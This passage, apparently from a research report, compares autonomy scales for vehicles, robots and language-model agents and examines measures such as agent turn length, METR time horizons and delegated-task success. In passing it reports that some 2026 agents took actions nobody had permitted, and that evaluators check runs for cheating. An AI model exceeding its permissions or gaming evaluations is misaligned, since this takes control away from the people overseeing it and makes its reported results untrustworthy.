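The axes overlap. A wall in a vehicle's way is part of the environment, but it also makes the mission harder, and the group considered merging the two kinds of complexity. Its members also disagreed about whether a mission is equally complex for a person and a machine. The group discussed adding a fourth axis for hardware differences, since a longer arm or a wider camera view lets a robot do more without help.

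Huang and colleagues also ask whether an ant has the same level of autonomy as an unmanned vehicle when both operate without human help. Both could be at the top of the axis for human independence. Only their missions and environments could then distinguish them, but many of the scales needed to measure these didn't exist yet. Even simple categories were difficult. For example, the draft list of soils includes clay, which a light vehicle may cross easily until heavy rain makes it nearly impassable.

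To rate a vehicle as a whole rather than for one mission, raters might have to break down every mission it can perform in every environment, which Huang and colleagues say would take enormous effort. RoboticLab's *Autonomy levels*, a teaching resource, adds that without standard scoring scales and a standard way to divide up tasks, competing companies could get different results for subjective reasons.

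According to NIST slides, the project joined a committee of the standards body SAE in January 2008. The 2007 framework works better as a checklist for writing requirements than as a measuring instrument. An army can use it to specify how much help a vehicle may need for a given mission and terrain, even if nobody can yet convert the terrain into a reliable number.

### A level with a stated operating domain

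The SAE levels of driving automation deal with context more simply. At levels 1 and 2, a feature helps with steering, speed or both, but a person has to watch the road. At level 3, the feature does the driving, but a person must take over on request. At level 4, it can bring the car to a safe stop by itself if something goes wrong. Manufacturers state an operational design domain for each feature, meaning the conditions they designed it for, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. Only a level 5 feature may have a domain without such limits.

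The domain is needed alongside the level because a higher level doesn't imply that a system can handle more varied conditions. A level 4 shuttle may run only on one campus route in daylight, while a level 3 feature may work on every motorway in a country. Ranking them by level alone would reflect the shuttle's lower need for human backup but ignore that the motorway feature can drive in many more places. The steps of the scale also differ in kind, since going from level 3 to level 4 changes who deals with failures, while going from level 4 to level 5 removes the limits on the domain.

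RoboticLab's table matches the SAE levels with scales for aircraft, ships and spacecraft. It explains that cars have to react quickly close to people, while ships meet fewer immediate hazards, so their autonomy can focus on efficient navigation with remote supervision. Spacecraft have to detect and survive faults on their own because messages take so long to arrive. The table helps translate between vocabularies, but a car and a spacecraft in the same row may have very different abilities.

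### Rating the machine apart from its mission

In *Development of a non-contextual model for determining the autonomy level*, Durst, Gray and Trentini (2013) object that existing models require extensive operational testing and produce a level for only one mission and environment. They prefer to test the machine's components alone and calculate a single number, its "non-contextual autonomous potential". *A Non-Contextual Model for Evaluating the Autonomy Level* (Durst, Gray and Trentini, 2011) presented an earlier version for ground vehicles.

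*Methods for Combining and Representing Non-Contextual Autonomy Scores for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) applies the model to seven small drones. The model divides a drone's architecture into four layers (perception, modelling, planning and execution), each building on the one before. The paper also compares several ways of combining the scores and describes the advantages and disadvantages of each. Even when the mission is left out, then, several ratings still have to be combined into one.

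The model also separates autonomy from success. As RoboticLab explains, a system that operates without help but fails its mission completely has the same autonomy level as one that succeeds. This agrees with Feng and colleagues' definition of autonomy but not with Antsaklis's.

Component tests can't remove context entirely. Engineers have to test an obstacle sensor on particular obstacles, distances and lighting, and a camera that does well in a bright laboratory may be useless in smoke. Such tests replace many real settings with one standard setting. They are still valuable because machines that go through the same tests can be compared on them, and laboratory tests are usually cheaper than field exercises.

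A year later, Durst, Gray and colleagues (2014) again included the mission in their measure, in *A Framework for Predicting the Mission-Specific Performance of Autonomous Unmanned Systems*. The new measure predicts how well a system can perform a given mission at a given level of autonomy. They calculated it for a drone that had to track a target, and compared the result with field tests. The measure allows for more autonomy making performance worse, and for one machine doing well on some missions and badly on others. A buyer choosing a drone for one job needs this prediction more than a general autonomy level. Durst and colleagues also note that the field had not validated and adopted a definitive measure of autonomy.

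### Goals and uncertainties

Antsaklis keeps the task and the setting but describes them abstractly, so that one definition covers cars, thermostats and organisations. A system counts as autonomous relative to a set of goals G and a set of uncertainties U if it can reach all the goals by itself, even when all the uncertainties are present.

Antsaklis ranks a system higher if it reaches the same goals under more uncertainties, and also if it reaches more goals under the same uncertainties. Together, these rules also rank a system higher if it is ahead in both respects. If A achieves the goals G₁ under the uncertainties U₁, and B achieves G₂ under U₂, we can compare the sets. On this evidence, A is at least as autonomous as B if G₁ contains G₂ and U₁ contains U₂. This is dominance again, applied to sets instead of ratings.

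The definition ranks one system above another only if the first can manage every combination of goals and uncertainties that the second can, and at least one more. Describing each system by a single set of goals and a single set of uncertainties can misrepresent what it can do. Suppose robot A delivers parcels in any weather, and robot B both delivers and collects them in dry weather. B has more goals and A has more uncertainties, so neither description contains the other. But B may also be able to deliver in the rain, and need dry weather only for collecting. In that case B can do everything that A can and more, so it should rank higher.

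Antsaklis also proposes a formula that would rank every pair. He defines the level of autonomy L as the measure of the goals multiplied by the measure of the uncertainties, or alternatively as the measure of the goals divided by the measure of the outside intervention the system needs. The measure of goals should reflect their number, importance and complexity, and the measure of uncertainties should reflect their number, size and frequency. He has no general procedure for combining these into a number, so anyone using the formula must still choose how to weight them.

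His application of the formula to the SAE levels shows how much depends on such choices. He sets the measure of goals at 10 for every level, and the other measure by stipulation. In one version he spaces the uncertainties almost evenly from 0.1 to 10. In another he spaces the interventions almost evenly from 10 down to 0.1. The results are:

| SAE level | L with evenly spaced uncertainties | L with evenly spaced interventions |
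|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 20 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 40 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 60 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 80 | 5 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 |

Level 5 is 1.25 times as autonomous as level 4 in the first version and 20 times as autonomous in the second. Both versions keep the already known order of the levels, and the distances between levels come from the spacing Antsaklis chose. The calculation also leaves out the operating domain, where most of the uncertainties are. In the first version, the campus shuttle would get 80 and the motorway feature 60, even if motorways are far less predictable than the campus.

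Antsaklis also suggests entropy as a general measure of uncertainty. Entropy depends on how many outcomes are possible and how evenly probability is spread among them, but not on how difficult or serious they are. Sixteen equally likely road surfaces have an entropy of 4 bits, while whether a child will run into the road has at most 1 bit. Yet the child is probably harder for a driving system to deal with.

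### Carrying a rating over to another setting

A rating that includes more context describes what a system did more accurately but applies to fewer other situations. With ten missions and ten environments, there are 100 combinations to test for every machine. A single number for the machine avoids this work, but a rescue team can't tell from it whether the robot will get through rubble.

Engineers can reuse a test result fairly safely when the new mission and conditions contain no difficulty that was missing from the test. A vehicle that crossed a rubble field alone at night in the rain will probably cross the same field on a dry day. The result doesn't carry over to a narrow bridge if the rubble field had none. Engineers also can't assume that a setting that is easier for one vehicle is easier for another, as the ditch and the bridge show.

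Evaluators can also compare machines by testing them in a common setting. Huang and colleagues mention that NIST was developing test arenas with adjustable difficulty for search-and-rescue robots. If two robots attempt the same task in the same arena, and evaluators count the operators' help in the same way, they can compare the amounts of help directly, without a formula for environmental complexity. Rescue teams would still need evidence that robots that do well in the arena also do well in collapsed buildings.

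## Levels of autonomy for language-model agents, and why they do not match

In the vehicle examples, operators mostly stepped in because the terrain was difficult. A language-model agent may also stop for help because its user has told it to. In one mode of Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, the developer reviews every action, while other modes approve some or most actions automatically. According to Anthropic, the developer can switch modes during a session by pressing Shift+Tab. The agent may therefore need much less help in the second half of a task than in the first, though only its mode has changed.

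Researchers and companies published many autonomy scales for language-model agents in 2025 and 2026. Most have five or six levels, and several are modeled on the SAE levels for cars. But the same agent in the same setting can be level 1 on one scale and level 3 on another.

### Scales based on roles

Feng and colleagues describe five versions of a research agent, one for each of their levels of autonomy. They base the levels on the user's role. Each version gets the same request, to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release.

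| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds | Control the user must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the work, and the agent suggests searches or writes summaries | Calling on the agent, or approving its actions |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both edit the plan and divide the tasks between them | Taking over the agent's work at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for the user's preferences and expertise | Giving detailed feedback |
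| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential | Approving consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report | An emergency off switch |

The difference between levels 3 and 4 is clearest near the end of the task, when a level 3 agent may ask what the user wants from the final report, while a level 4 agent has already chosen a format and only asks for confirmation.

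Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from capability, so they treat the level as the developer's design choice and don't assume that a higher level is better. For example, a user who wants to learn a skill may be better off with an agent at level 1 or 2, because an agent that did the whole task would leave them nothing to practise.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) sorts agents into risk tiers and uses the scale to describe how much freedom each agent has. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the scale to 30 widely used agents, based on public information and correspondence with developers. It found that most agents cover a range of levels, which a single number would hide. ChatGPT Agent ranges from level 2 to level 4, and Perplexity's Comet browser from level 4 to level 5. HubSpot's Breeze is at levels 1 to 3 while a business user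 sets up a workflow, and at level 5 once events such as a change in a database trigger that workflow.

*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) objects that Feng and colleagues reduce autonomy to an interface decision for specific tasks and leave out sustained self-directed behaviour. The objection is fair, because their five levels all start from a user's request and so cover executive autonomy but not motivational autonomy.

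*Defining AI Agents* also reproduces a scale by Morris and colleagues, which names the AI's role rather than the user's. Its levels 1 to 5 are tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. Feng and colleagues use two of the same names for the user's role, but in the opposite order, with "collaborator" at level 2 and "consultant" at level 3. The survey also includes a four-step scale from the OECD, in which the system only makes recommendations, acts once a person approves, acts unless a person stops it, or acts without any human involvement.

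### Autonomy as one part of a profile

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate autonomy from A.0 to A.5 by how much an agent can do without its principal, usually the person or people who direct it. At A.2 it can do a range of tasks, but the principal must be ready to take over at any time. At A.3 it can do most tasks but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. At A.4 it can do everything by itself in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it needs no oversight.

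Autonomy is one of four dimensions in their profiles. Efficacy is how much an agent can affect its environment, and how much that environment matters to people. Goal complexity ranges from having no goal to generating new goals without limit. Generality ranges from a single speciality, such as one game, to every cognitive task that humans can do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
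|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

Claude dominates both AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5, and the Waymo car dominates AlphaGo. The other three pairs are incomparable. The car, for example, rates higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality.

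Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid the problems of a total by keeping the four ratings separate, but their efficacy level is itself a sum. An agent that can only observe gets E.0. Any other agent gets 1, 2 or 3 for the size of its impact, plus 0 if its environment is simulated, 1 if it can affect the world only through people, or 2 if it acts on the physical world directly. An agent with slight direct influence on the physical world therefore ties at E.3 with one that completely controls a simulation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer these values only as initial guidance and say the weights may need adjusting.

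### Reading the code

Neither framework's levels specify where a rater should look for evidence. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) proposes reading an agent's orchestration code, the software that connects a language model to its tools, users and other agents. Reading code costs less than running an agent on a set of tasks, and the agent can't do any damage during the assessment.

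They tried this on ten applications that developers had built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. Three researchers graded each application low, middle or high on five attributes, two about the agent's impact and three about human oversight. Many grades depend on specific settings in the code, such as an AutoGen agent's setting for human input, which can be "always", "terminate" or "never".

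| Attribute | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Applications graded low, middle, high | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 0, 2, 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | Internet and the local machine | 1, 2, 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | A fixed sequence of interactions | No limit on interactions | 2, 5, 3 | 0.67 |
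| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 2, 1, 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 5, 5, 0 | 0.47 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more than chance. It was 0.64 over all the attributes together, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial. Kappa was low for actions partly because the applications were so similar. Nearly all of them got a "high" for actions, so raters would often have agreed by chance. If the raters used each grade about as often as it appears in the final results, two raters agreed on actions about 78% of the time and on orchestration about 80% of the time. Actions were also hard to grade because developers can add their own tools, and AutoGen's settings don't show what those tools do.

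The code shows when an agent must consult someone, but not how much that consultation matters. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs approval for every mouse click, and say the answer may depend on the actions involved. Applications with several agents are also hard to grade. In Dream Team, for example, one sub-agent involves a person, but the sub-agents that carry out the work do not.

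### Permission, ability and asking for help

The ExxonMobil framework by Zheng and colleagues has separate scales for an agent's permissions and its ability. On the permission scale, an agent at A2 only gives advice. At A3 it carries out a workflow, and each action needs human approval, a way to undo it or some other protection against harm. At A4 people set the goal and limits beforehand and don't approve individual steps. At A5 the organisation delegates the authority to make decisions. On the ability scale, which runs from C1 to C5, an agent at C4 can work at A4 but not at A5.

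*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) uses "autonomy" to mean something close to what Zheng and colleagues call "ability". It groups tasks by complexity and defines an agent's autonomy level as the highest complexity at which its success rate passes a chosen threshold, so an agent that has to wait for permission before every step could still reach the top level.

On Mirsky's scale (*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, 2025), an agent moves from level 2 to level 3 when it can recognise for itself that it needs help. A robot vacuum cleaner that cleans a room but needs a person to get it past new obstacles is at level 2. A surgical robot that stitches a wound by itself and calls the surgeon if it encounters unexpected bleeding is at level 3, because it decides when to hand over control. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) places agents that send emails and run commands at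 level 2 because they don't reliably recognise when a task is beyond them. An agent that learned to call for help at the right moments would therefore move up Mirsky's scale, but consulting people more often could move it down Feng and colleagues' scale.

Other scales cover a single kind of work. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) defines six levels for coding agents, numbered 0 to 5. At level 1 the agent asks before doing anything consequential, at level 2 it takes on a bounded task, and at level 3 it works until it meets a measurable goal. At level 4 several agents work in parallel, and at level 5 a manager agent assigns work to others. Osmani thinks a single scale mixes how far one agent can go alone with how well people can coordinate many agents, and prefers to plot the two on separate axes.

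### One coding agent in two settings

Suppose a coding agent receives a bug report and makes its own plan. It edits files and runs commands and tests on a developer's computer, with internet access. It logs every step and stops after a set number of rounds. In the first setting, the developer must approve every action. In the second, the software approves every action automatically, and the developer does other work but can still interrupt. Claude Code comes close to both settings, although Anthropic excludes some actions from automatic approval in every mode.

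The most natural readings of the schemes give these ratings, with goal complexity and generality taken from the profile of Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Scheme | Developer approves every action | Software approves every action |
|---|---|---|
| User's role (Feng and colleagues) | 1 | 4 or 5 |
| OECD scale | Second of four steps | Third of four steps |
| Autonomy (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | A.2 | A.4 |
| Efficacy (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | E.3 | E.4 |
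| Goal complexity and generality (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | GC.4, G.3 | GC.4, G.3 |
| Human in the loop (Cihon and colleagues) | Low | High |
| Actions and environment (Cihon and colleagues) | High | High |
| Orchestration and observability (Cihon and colleagues) | Middle | Middle |
| Permission (Zheng and colleagues) | A3 | A4 |
| Ability (Zheng and colleagues) | C4 | C4 |
| Support and handover (Mirsky) | 1 | 2 or higher |
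| Coding levels (Osmani) | 1 | 2 or 3 |
| Hardest tasks completed (*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*) | No change | No change |

Most of the ratings that change concern what people have to do, while the ratings for the agent's tools and abilities stay the same. Since the scales are ordinal, going from 1 to 4 on one scale isn't necessarily a bigger change than going from A3 to A4 on another.

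Efficacy is an exception because it concerns the agent's impact but still changes with the approval setting. When the developer approves every action, the agent can affect the world only through a human decision, which puts it in the middle category of environment. Automatic approval removes that human decision, and the closest remaining category is the physical world, although a software repository isn't really physical. Changing this one setting raises both autonomy and efficacy, so adding the two ratings would count the change twice.

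Several entries depend on how a rater reads the wording. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe what an agent "can" do, and a rater who takes this literally would give A.4 in both settings. Zheng and colleagues would also allow A3 in the second setting if somebody could undo every action. Edits to files under version control may be reversible, but not every command the agent can run is. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the first setting is level 1 because the agent needs approval before it acts, but unlike their other level 1 agents, it does its own planning. In the second setting, the level depends on whether the agent still asks for help when it is stuck. The developer can also take over at any time, which Feng and colleagues associate with level 2.

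An inspector may not be able to tell the settings apart by reading the code, because the code is identical in both if the user can switch between them while the agent runs. The inspector can report the default and the available options, but has to watch the agent in use or ask its users to learn which one they choose.

### How far autonomy is a design choice

The comparison supports Feng and colleagues' main point, because a single setting changed how much the agent depends on its user without changing its abilities. The result is also hard to reconcile with *Mind The Gap* (2026), a critique of AI law that calls it a fallacy to treat autonomy as a matter of degree instead of a difference in architecture. The coding agent has the same architecture in both settings but is much more independent in one of them.

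An agent's design only reflects how involved the developer intends the user to be. A user who approves every request without reading it is in practice an observer, and Feng and colleagues list such meaningless approvals as an open problem. In 2026, some agents also did things that nobody had permitted, so we can't tell from the design alone how autonomously an agent will act.

Approval also doesn't change an action's effects. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adapts Feng and colleagues' levels and adds a separate scale for an agent's operational reach. Whether anyone can undo an action belongs on that second scale. If the coding agent deletes the only copy of a database, the data are gone whether or not the developer approved the deletion.

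Feng and colleagues also propose a test, called assisted evaluation, that doesn't fit easily with their view of autonomy as a design choice. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate is below a chosen threshold, a standby user starts giving approvals and rejections, as at level 4. If that isn't enough, the user also gives advice, as at level 3, and so on until the agent reaches the threshold. The help it needed determines its level.

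Suppose the coding agent can complete every task in the set. With automatic approval, it passes the first round and gets level 5. With manual approval, it fails the first round because it can't act without the user, but it passes once the user approves its requests. This suggests level 4, although the same agent is at level 1 when judged by the controls its design gives the user. A weaker agent with automatic approval might need advice and end up at level 3. The test therefore measures the least help an agent needs to succeed, which depends on both its design and its ability.

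### What level 3 means

Seven of the scales define level 3 as follows:

| Scale | An agent at level 3 |
|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | plans and does most of the work, and consults the user |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | can do most tasks alone but needs input for critical decisions |
| Morris and colleagues | works with a person as an equal |
| Zheng and colleagues, permission | carries out a workflow under supervision |
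| Zheng and colleagues, ability | can reason, plan and use tools to complete tasks that people define |
| Mirsky | decides when to hand control back to a person |
| Osmani | works until it meets a measurable goal |

The scales differ partly because they rate different things. Zheng and colleagues describe a system for oil-field engineers, who have to review about 20,000 field reports a year. Its ability is rated C3, but the company permits it only to give advice (A2), because a wrong decision about underground equipment is hard to reverse. Someone told only that it was a "level 3 agent" might expect it to act on its own conclusions.

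The scales also differ in whose involvement counts. Feng and colleagues consider the user who made the request, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count any external control, including control by another AI system. This difference matters for coding agents because another program can now approve their actions. Osmani describes a feature of OpenAI's Codex that passes some approvals to a separate reviewer agent. If the reviewer blocks half of the coding agent's actions, the agent is still independent of its user, but not of external control. A similar question arises with the Breeze workflows, because the person who sets one up is closely involved at that stage but may not be involved once it runs.

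Finally, the scales have different numbers of steps. Level 3 is the middle of Feng and colleagues' five levels but the fourth of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's six, which start at 0. Rescaling them to the same length would not make them comparable, because the steps have no known size and the top levels have different requirements. Feng and colleagues' top level requires only that the agent work without its user. In *Data Agents* (2026), an agent at the top level must also invent methods that go beyond existing ones. Osmani's top two levels require several agents, so a single agent can't reach them however independent it is.

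### What a conversion table would need

A table can convert levels on one scale into levels on another only if all agents at the same level on the first are also at the same level on the second. This is not true of Zheng and colleagues' ability scale and Feng and colleagues' scale. The coding agent is at C4 on the ability scale in both settings, but on Feng and colleagues' scale it is at level 1 in one setting and level 4 or 5 in the other. The reverse conversion fails too, because a weak agent can also be at level 5. Rewording the levels would not fix this, because the two scales rate different objects.

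Conversion can also fail when two scales rate similar things. Staufer and colleagues required agents in their index to have at least "intermediate autonomy", which is Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.3, and stated that this corresponds to level 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also put AlphaGo at A.3. People start and end its games and deal with technical problems, but AlphaGo chooses every move itself, so it is much closer to Feng and colleagues' level 4 or 5. The mismatch probably does little harm in the index, where the level is only a minimum for inclusion. It would matter more if somebody used the same rule to convert the ratings of all 30 agents.

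Some published comparisons are more cautious. Mirsky writes that most of the levels on a ten-level scale for robots map clearly onto the six levels of the newer scale. Even a complete mapping would merge some of the ten, so nobody could recover the original ratings from the converted ones. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) notes that its own level 3 only partly overlaps with level 3 on a comparable scale, where an agent detects incidents but doesn't diagnose or fix them. Cihon and colleagues print five scales side by side as an overview, but systems in the same row can have little in common except the number. The third row includes a car that relies on a human fallback and an AI system that can do tasks of up to a few hours.

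A reliable table would first have to state what each scale rates, whose involvement counts and which settings the agents use. Raters could then place the same agents on both scales and report how often each pair of levels occurs. If agents at A.3 ranged from level 2 to level 5, the table should give that range. The sample should include very capable agents under close supervision and weak agents that run unsupervised, because scales that agree on ordinary cases may disagree on these.

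It may be easier to record the facts behind the levels. For a coding agent, these include who makes the plan, which actions need approval and from whom, who can interrupt, what the agent can access, whether it hands over tasks that are beyond its ability, and how hard a task it can complete. Anyone with this record could work out the agent's level on most of the scales above, and perhaps on scales that don't exist yet.

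*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends a single autonomy framework for its field, with capability, generality, reliability and risk reported separately. Researchers in the field would then not need to convert between frameworks, but agents at the same level could still differ a great deal. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) therefore suggests reporting, alongside the level, the share of important decisions that require a person to step in. For the coding agent, this share is 100% in the first setting and zero in the second.

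## Numerical measures of autonomy and what each one counts

The share of important decisions that require a person is found by counting, so anyone with the agent's log and a rule for which decisions matter should get the same figure. In his commentary on Thórisson and Helgasson, Brandon Rohrer asked for numbers so that researchers could show that an architecture had improved. A total of plus marks is poorly suited to this, since a rise from 15 to 17 might come from the judges rather than the architecture.

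*Feasibility of Turing-Style Tests for Autonomous Aerial Vehicle “Intelligence”* (Young, 2007) gives more practical reasons. Engineers can't direct their effort at improving something they can't measure. Buyers have to choose between aircraft from competing vendors, and operators will want evidence of reliability before they trust an aircraft with anything harder than surveillance. Young, a NASA engineer, also lists what a good metric needs. Users and researchers should grasp it quickly, it should apply broadly within its field, and its scale should be graded rather than pass or fail. Results should also carry over from one test or mission to the next, which most of the measures below have trouble achieving.

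### How long an agent runs before it stops

The simplest measure is how long an agent works before it stops. In its study of Claude Code, Anthropic timed each turn, which begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median turn took about 45 seconds and hardly changed.

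Anthropic considers the longest turns more informative than the median, because a fast-growing product keeps gaining new users, who are more cautious. This is reasonable, but the longest turns also depend on who uses the product. They became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled within about a month and people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work, so the change probably doesn't mean that the agent became less autonomous.

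Time-based measures also give a higher score to an agent that takes longer to do the same work. Anthropic offers a mode in which its model Opus 4.6 produces text 2.5 times as fast. If a 50-minute turn were spent entirely on producing text, this mode would shorten it to 20 minutes, although the agent would take the same actions with no more help. Splitting the work among several agents that run in parallel also shortens turns.

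The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause and that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements probably contributed.

In Anthropic's data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the software approve every action in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. This suggests that experienced users grant more autonomy. But they also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which seems at first to contradict that.

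New users probably interrupt less often than experienced users because someone who approves each action has little need to interrupt. Suppose two users each have 100 turns with ten actions per turn. The new user approves all 1,000 actions by hand and interrupts five times, while the experienced user approves none and interrupts nine times. The experienced user's interruption rate is nearly double, but they intervene only 9 times in total, compared with 1,005 for the new user. A metric that counted only interruptions would wrongly rank the new user's deployment as more autonomous.

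A turn also ends when the agent stops to ask a question, and turn length doesn't distinguish these stops from finished tasks. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped, the most common reason was to let the user choose between approaches (35% of cases). In 12% of cases, it needed a password or some other access.

The study found that, among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 from August to December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The two results are more convincing together than alone. If people had merely stopped correcting the agent, interventions would have fallen, but the success rate should not have risen. However, Claude itself judged which tasks were hard and which had succeeded, and interventions per session would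 also fall if sessions became shorter.

Another way to study usage is to look at what people ask for. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed the use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. It found that the share of individual users who had requested at least one task estimated to take a human more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold from the start of 2026. This measures how much people are willing to delegate, so a user counts even if the agent returns something useless.

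### How hard a task an agent can finish

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposes measuring what agents can complete by their 50% time horizon. This is the time humans need for tasks that the agent completes successfully half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. For most tasks, the geometric mean of the successful attempts becomes the task's length, and for some METR relies on expert estimates. An agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task, the curve can be written as

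p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ),

where p(t) is the agent's chance of success, h is its 50% time horizon and b determines how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the agent succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. If b is 0.5, the 50% horizon is still two hours, but tasks have to be as short as seven and a half minutes for an 80% chance. METR therefore reports an 80% horizon as well.

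The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is an average, and the chance of success on each task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It may therefore fail at a particular two-hour task however often it tries.

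According to METR, the time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. In this report's terms, the time horizon measures capability with human help fixed at zero. A coding agent has the same time horizon whether a developer or the software approves each action, because the test involves no developer.

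The time horizon is still relevant to autonomy as Antsaklis defines it, since it shows which goals an agent can reach without intervention. But the agent faces little uncertainty, because METR's tasks are self-contained, clearly specified and automatically checkable. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when their work was judged as a whole instead of by automatic checks.

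### The latest time horizons and their limits

Time horizons have grown faster than METR could build tasks to measure them. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Soon afterwards, it measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five for Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly everything in the suite. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

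In November 2026, METR published a new version with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models did worse where the work required judgement. METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

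The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the time horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were all too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, every time horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could be anything from about 5 to 28 hours. Taking account of people's failed attempts raised time horizons by 28 to 47%. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, the time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less.

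Such shifts affect the reported distance between two agents more than their ranking, because an error in the human times affects both agents. The distance is also hard to interpret, because METR's curve assumes that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and Fithian (2026) shows in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that it doesn't. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly increased between about two and 30 minutes of human time, and rose almost in a straight line elsewhere. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Hours of human work form a ratio scale, so an agent with a ten-hour horizon can do tasks twice as long as one with a five-hour horizon, but this doesn't make it twice as capable, let alone twice as autonomous.

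### How much delegated work needs no help

Evaluators can also count how often agents finish real assignments alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) does this for the company's own researchers and their coding agents. The results appear in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

| Estimated human time for the task | Completed without human help, March 2026 | Completed without human help, October 2026 |
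|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This measure is closer than the other two to what people ordinarily mean by autonomy. Unlike turn length, it requires the agent to succeed, and unlike the time horizon, it covers work that somebody wanted done. But the researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI warns that those choices may have changed.

Such a change could have a large effect, because success depends heavily on the type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help in 79% of cases when they monitored training runs for problems, but in only 25% when they wrote the code that serves models to users. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work and the agents never improved, the overall success rate would be about 30% when monitoring made up 10% of the tasks and about 47% when it made up 40%. Comparing the same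 mixture of tasks in both months would remove this effect. Within each type, though, researchers might still learn to pick the tasks that agents can handle.

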